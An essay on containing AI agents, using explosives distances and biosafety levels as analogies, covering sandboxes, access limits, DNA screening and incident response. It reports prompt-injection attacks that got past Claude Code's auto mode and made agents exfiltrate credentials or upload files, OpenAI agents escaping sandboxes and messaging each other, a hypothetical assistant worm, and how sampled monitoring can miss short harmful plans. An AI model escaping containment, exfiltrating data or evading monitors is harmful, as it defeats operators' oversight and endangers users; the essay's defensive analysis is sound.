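where W is the weight of the explosives and K is a constant that depends on what needs protecting. U.S. military rules use a K of about 40 for houses near moderate stocks, with distance in feet and weight in pounds. By this formula, 1,000 pounds needs 400 feet and 8,000 pounds needs 800 feet, so eight times the explosive needs only twice the distance. The cube root comes from geometry. The energy of the blast grows with the weight, but it spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. Flying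 fragments follow different rules, so the regulations also set minimum distances.

A hazard can therefore grow without putting more people in danger, provided that the limit around it grows too. For explosives, the required distance grows more slowly than the quantity stored. By contrast, nobody can measure an AI model's capability and use a formula to calculate the protection it needs. Distance does not stop an agent that can reach a server on another continent as easily as one next door. Greater capability may also help an agent get past the limits around it, a problem that does not arise with a larger stock of explosives.

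The explosives rules on splitting a stock do carry over to AI agents. A site manager can divide explosives among several stores, and each store then needs only the safety distance required for its own contents. But if the stores are so close together that one could set off the next, the rules count them as a single large store. OpenAI treated its agents as many small, separate risks, but the agents could leave one another messages, so they were closer to one large risk.

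Laboratories match their precautions to the pathogen. Ordinary good practice is enough at biosafety level 1, where the microbes rarely make healthy adults ill. Researchers who handle deadly viruses such as Ebola work at level 4, where they wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets in rooms with filtered air. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on this system in 2023. Each level sets the safeguards for models with a given degree of dangerous capability.

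A virologist can usually classify a known pathogen before it enters the building, but a developer can test a model only after building it, and the tests may miss some of its skills. A laboratory also tries to let nothing out, while an AI company earns money by letting millions of people use its model. Even in laboratories, containment sometimes fails, as it did when SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 outbreak had ended.

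For AI, outside limits can surround the model, restrict who uses it or protect the things it might damage.

### Limits around the model

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users looked less closely at each request as they saw more of them.

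Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent change files in its project folder but blocks network access by default. The agent seldom needs permission inside the sandbox, so permission requests fell by 84%. Unusually for such a limit, it made the product more convenient as well as safer.

A later feature called auto mode gives many of the remaining decisions to a second AI model. This model misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent issued 100,000 commands, 100 of them overeager, auto mode would stop 83 of the overeager commands and let 17 through, while also blocking about 400 harmless ones. About five out of six blocked commands would be harmless.

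Attackers can get through more often than those averages suggest. The software developer Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who estimates that it got past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command.

Limits on access can prevent harm when a model's judgment fails. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Anthropic, its model-level defenses had nothing suspicious to detect because the instruction came from the user. Blocking outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't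 read them would have stopped the theft, however reasonable the prompt looked.

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products in a different way. Cowork, the product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| Product | Where code runs | What a failure mainly affects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session | The agent can't work directly on the user's computer |
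| Claude Code | Sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder | The user has to judge requests to go further |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user shares | Slower start, and the employer's security software can't see inside |

Even when these barriers work, data can leave through a permitted route. Cowork needs Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to those servers under an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there.

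In a similar but harmless case, Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a type of virtual machine that its own environment couldn't run. The agent used its access to GitHub, a site for storing and testing code, to run the tests on GitHub's computers. It didn't bypass any restrictions, but it had more computing resources than its immediate environment provided.

Permissions need to cover what an agent may do with a service as well as whether it can reach it. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a gym's agent whose permission specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. A sandbox would not have fixed that, because the agent needed the booking service for its job.

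Another limit makes an agent's actions easier to undo. Cowork can give Claude permission to read and write in a folder but not to delete. In the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, recent backups made otherwise permanent losses temporary. But only some kinds of harm can be undone. A company can restore a deleted customer list, but it can't undo the disclosure if someone steals the list.

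### Limits on who uses the model

A developer can also limit misuse by choosing who can use its models. It might verify a user's identity and profession before a model helps with sensitive work, or release a model in stages, starting with a small group. These measures mainly reduce the number of harmful attempts. If a criminal steals an approved user's account, the model can do as much damage as it could without the restriction.

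In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave selected organizations access to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards improve. The restriction in effect delays wider access, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

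Suppose a new model could exploit 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and organizations with early access fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. About 280 flaws are left after 12 weeks, and about 80 after 24 weeks. If nobody fixes anything, delaying wider release only postpones the attacks. The delay also prevents a small hospital without early access from using the model to check its own systems.

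Many companies have promised to add protections when their models reach certain capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, compares twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These policies tie the strength of the outside limits to the model's capability, as the biosafety levels tie precautions to the pathogen. But each policy covers only the company that wrote it. METR's list did not include Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, two Chinese developers whose models did well enough in security tests for this gap to matter.

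Restrictions on release also don't address failures that happen at the developer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before the public could use the main model involved. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their earlier work paid too little attention to risks during model development and testing.

Both kinds of limit stop working against misuse once a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on a private computer, where the developer can't check the user's identity, monitor requests or close the account. The user decides what network access the model gets and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers that the model has a dangerous skill. A criminal has no reason to run the model in a sandbox, though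 a hospital that downloads it can still use one to protect itself from the model's mistakes.

Staged access to closed models delays the spread of a capability only until downloadable models catch up. A developer of downloadable models can also start with a small group, but it cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### Protecting what a model could damage

Backups, software updates that fix flaws, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and incident response teams work whether the attacker is a person, a closed model or a downloaded one. Their main advantage over the other outside limits is that they don't depend on a model's cooperation or its developer's honesty, though incomplete coverage is their main weakness.

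Once an organization installs a patch for a software flaw, even the most capable model can't use that flaw. But many organizations take weeks or months to install patches. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations fully fixed only about 54% of exploited flaws in network equipment such as firewalls during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Even AI companies can be slow. The cryptographer Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt the server its agents had misused, it left in place an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

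Ellis (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, that AI is widening the gap between attackers and defenders. An attacker can use AI to write and test attacks on newly disclosed flaws without anyone's approval, while a defender may need budget approval, a review of every change and a replacement for old software that no longer gets updates. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install an update, and attackers used to need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The company was exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company still takes 30, the exposure rises to 29 days.

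A person planning a biological attack may need to order DNA from a supplier. In DNA screening, the supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A perfect plan from a model doesn't remove the need for materials, so screening can limit the harm even after every safeguard on the model has failed.

The evidence on how well screening DNA orders works is mixed. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then released updates that raised detection to about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. So AI can weaken this limit as well, but defenders can repair it without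 changing the AI. Neither test measured how many attacks screening prevents. A determined buyer can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so a rule that covers most of the market may prevent much less harm than its coverage suggests.

Incident response limits harm by cutting short a failure that is already under way. If damage builds up steadily, then

harm given a failure = damage per hour × hours until someone stops it

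Suppose an agent does $1,000 of damage an hour and responders stop it after 100 hours. The total is $100,000. If a more capable agent does $10,000 of damage an hour, responders have to stop it within 10 hours to keep the total the same. The safe distance from explosives only doubles when the quantity increases eightfold, but responders have to act ten times faster when an agent does damage ten times faster. OpenAI took more than a month to act after its agents first reached the internet in late May.

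RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers set clear rules for escalating a warning, practice using them and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly. It also suggests that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Such measures might have helped OpenAI act on its early warnings, but there have been too few serious AI incidents to test whether they work by comparing prepared organizations with unprepared ones.

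### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that protecting society in this way deserves far more attention. The November essay calls resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and argues that it should become central. They expect capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, aligning the best models and keeping them away from dangerous people can't be enough, because someone will always have access to a capable model without those protections.

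The argument is about where additional effort should go, and it is compatible with continuing to make models safer. It is strongest for misuse with downloaded weights, where the other outside limits fail. It is weaker for harms that society can't absorb or reverse. Hospitals can prepare for a cyberattack by practicing with paper records, but a pandemic would still kill many people even with better preparation.

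They also think the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in AI, will determine how quickly AI transforms society. Slow change would delay the spread of AI in hospitals and government offices, giving people time to adapt. But it also creates a difficulty for their proposal, because replacing old software and training emergency staff are organizational changes too, and attackers don't have to wait for them. Slow institutions could therefore delay the benefits of AI more than they delay attacks.

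Meanwhile, organizations are making themselves more dependent on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than operators can protect against the risks. An electricity company that uses AI to balance its grid may be more efficient, but it can be more fragile if its staff no longer know how to do the job by hand. Keeping that skill costs money every year and has no visible benefit until something goes wrong, which may partly explain why people neglect resilience.

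### Whether sandboxes are enough

How much an agent's skill at escaping matters depends on how much damage it can do after it gets out.

Suppose a failure costs $50,000 if the sandbox holds and $2 million if it doesn't. If the agent gets out in a share q of failures, then

average harm = $50,000 × (1 − q) + $2,000,000 × q

The average cost per failure is $69,500 when q is 1%, $245,000 when q is 10%, and just over $1 million when q is 50%. The sandbox is worth having in all three cases, since every failure would cost $2 million without it. But an operator who assumes that q will stay at 1% as models improve may badly underestimate the harm.

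Security experts disagree about how much the 2026 incidents show about q. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks that a downloadable model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable tools, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. He did not report testing this. If he is right, the incident is weak evidence of growing capability, and competent engineering could have prevented it. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports a similar reaction from security experts, who want tighter oversight but see no reason to panic.

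There is also evidence that ordinary isolation is no longer enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of standard virtual machines so often that the tester considered them inadequate for such agents. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the standard virtual machines and sandboxes in its products had held, and that the weak points were parts it had built itself. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic was describing products in normal use, while the later test gave a model with strong hacking skills the task of getting out.

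Green raises a different problem, which would remain even if every sandbox were sound. OpenAI's agents each had their own sandbox but still influenced one another through the shared package service. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green asks readers to imagine people's personal assistants in place of the test agents, and email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package service. A worm, which is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next, could spread through such a system. Instructions hidden in an email could take over one assistant, which would then send them to others.

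A sandbox can't easily prevent this, because an assistant has to read and send messages to be useful. Each assistant could stay within its sandbox and normal permissions while the instructions spread. Suppose each assistant that receives the instructions passes them on to an average of two others that also follow them. After ten rounds, a single email has reached more than 1,000 new assistants. If filters cut the average to 0.9, the outbreak dies away, so a defense doesn't have to be perfect. But an assistant with more contacts or better writing skills could push the average above one again. Green's argument shows that such a worm is possible, and OpenAI's agents showed part of it in practice, but as far as Green knows, none has yet spread among the public's assistants.

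Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security experts that known methods would have prevented the OpenAI incident, and with AI safety researchers that controlling future agents is an unsolved problem. They think additional spending on control would help more than the same spending on alignment, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argued that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy changes. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

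One reason for optimism is that agents have so far been bad at hiding what they did, so people noticed the problem while the damage was still small, but that may change. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how models could become harder to test before release, monitor during use and investigate after an incident. Interviews can identify plausible ways for oversight to weaken, but they can't establish how fast it is weakening. Monitoring already has gaps. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

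*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* points out that even a reliable check may be too expensive to run on every action, and considers checking a random sample instead. If a developer checks 1% of actions and a harmful plan takes 100 recognizable steps, there is a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. The chance falls to about 10% if a more capable agent can do the same damage in ten steps, and to 1% if it needs only one. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting repeated misbehavior but unlikely to stop a single disastrous act.

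### What stronger limits cost

Operators can respond to more capable agents by isolating them better, for example by keeping passwords and keys from them. Willison describes a system in which the agent sees only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to an approved service, a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key, so the agent can use the service but can't steal the key. This would help against agents that collect credentials they come across, although an agent could still misuse the approved service.

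Better isolation can make a product less reliable. When Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic made it more reliable by moving the part that communicates with the user out of the virtual machine. Isolation also hides the agent from the people who are supposed to monitor it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of what Cowork did, but it concedes that these records don't replace live monitoring.

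As an extreme measure, a developer could encrypt the model so that even the computer running it could not read its work, and decrypt the model only after it had passed safety tests. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2010. *FHE can't save us* argues that the method needs so much computing power that it is unlikely to arrive in time to matter, even if hardware improves greatly. The method would also give whoever held the key a dangerous amount of power.

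Giving agents less access is a cheaper way to limit harm. Suppose an agent with full access to a company's systems does $100 of useful work a day, but on one day in 10,000 it fails, costing $2 million. The expected loss is $200 a day, twice the value of the agent's work. With narrower access, the agent does only $60 of useful work a day, but a failure costs at most $50,000. At the same failure rate, the expected loss is at most $5 a day, leaving the company an average net gain of at least $55 a day.

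Companies are tempted to widen access when a better model arrives. Suppose the full-access agent now did $300 of useful work a day with the same failures. After expected losses from failures, it would earn the company $100 a day, while the narrow version might earn $150 if its work also became more valuable. The narrow version would still be the better choice, but the company would give up $145 of useful work a day by choosing it. A competitor that ignored the risk would appear more productive on 9,999 days out of 10,000.

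Defenders can use AI too. The skill that lets a model exploit a flaw can help a software company find and fix it first, so greater capability may offset some of the harm it adds. But the defensive agent needs access to important code and systems, which increases the damage if it fails. People must also act on what the agent finds. If finding a flaw takes 10 days, writing a fix takes 5 and installing it everywhere takes 30, an AI that cuts the first two stages to one day in total shortens the process only from 45 days to 31. To shorten it much further, organizations would have to let software install updates with less human review, and a faulty update would then spread just as quickly.
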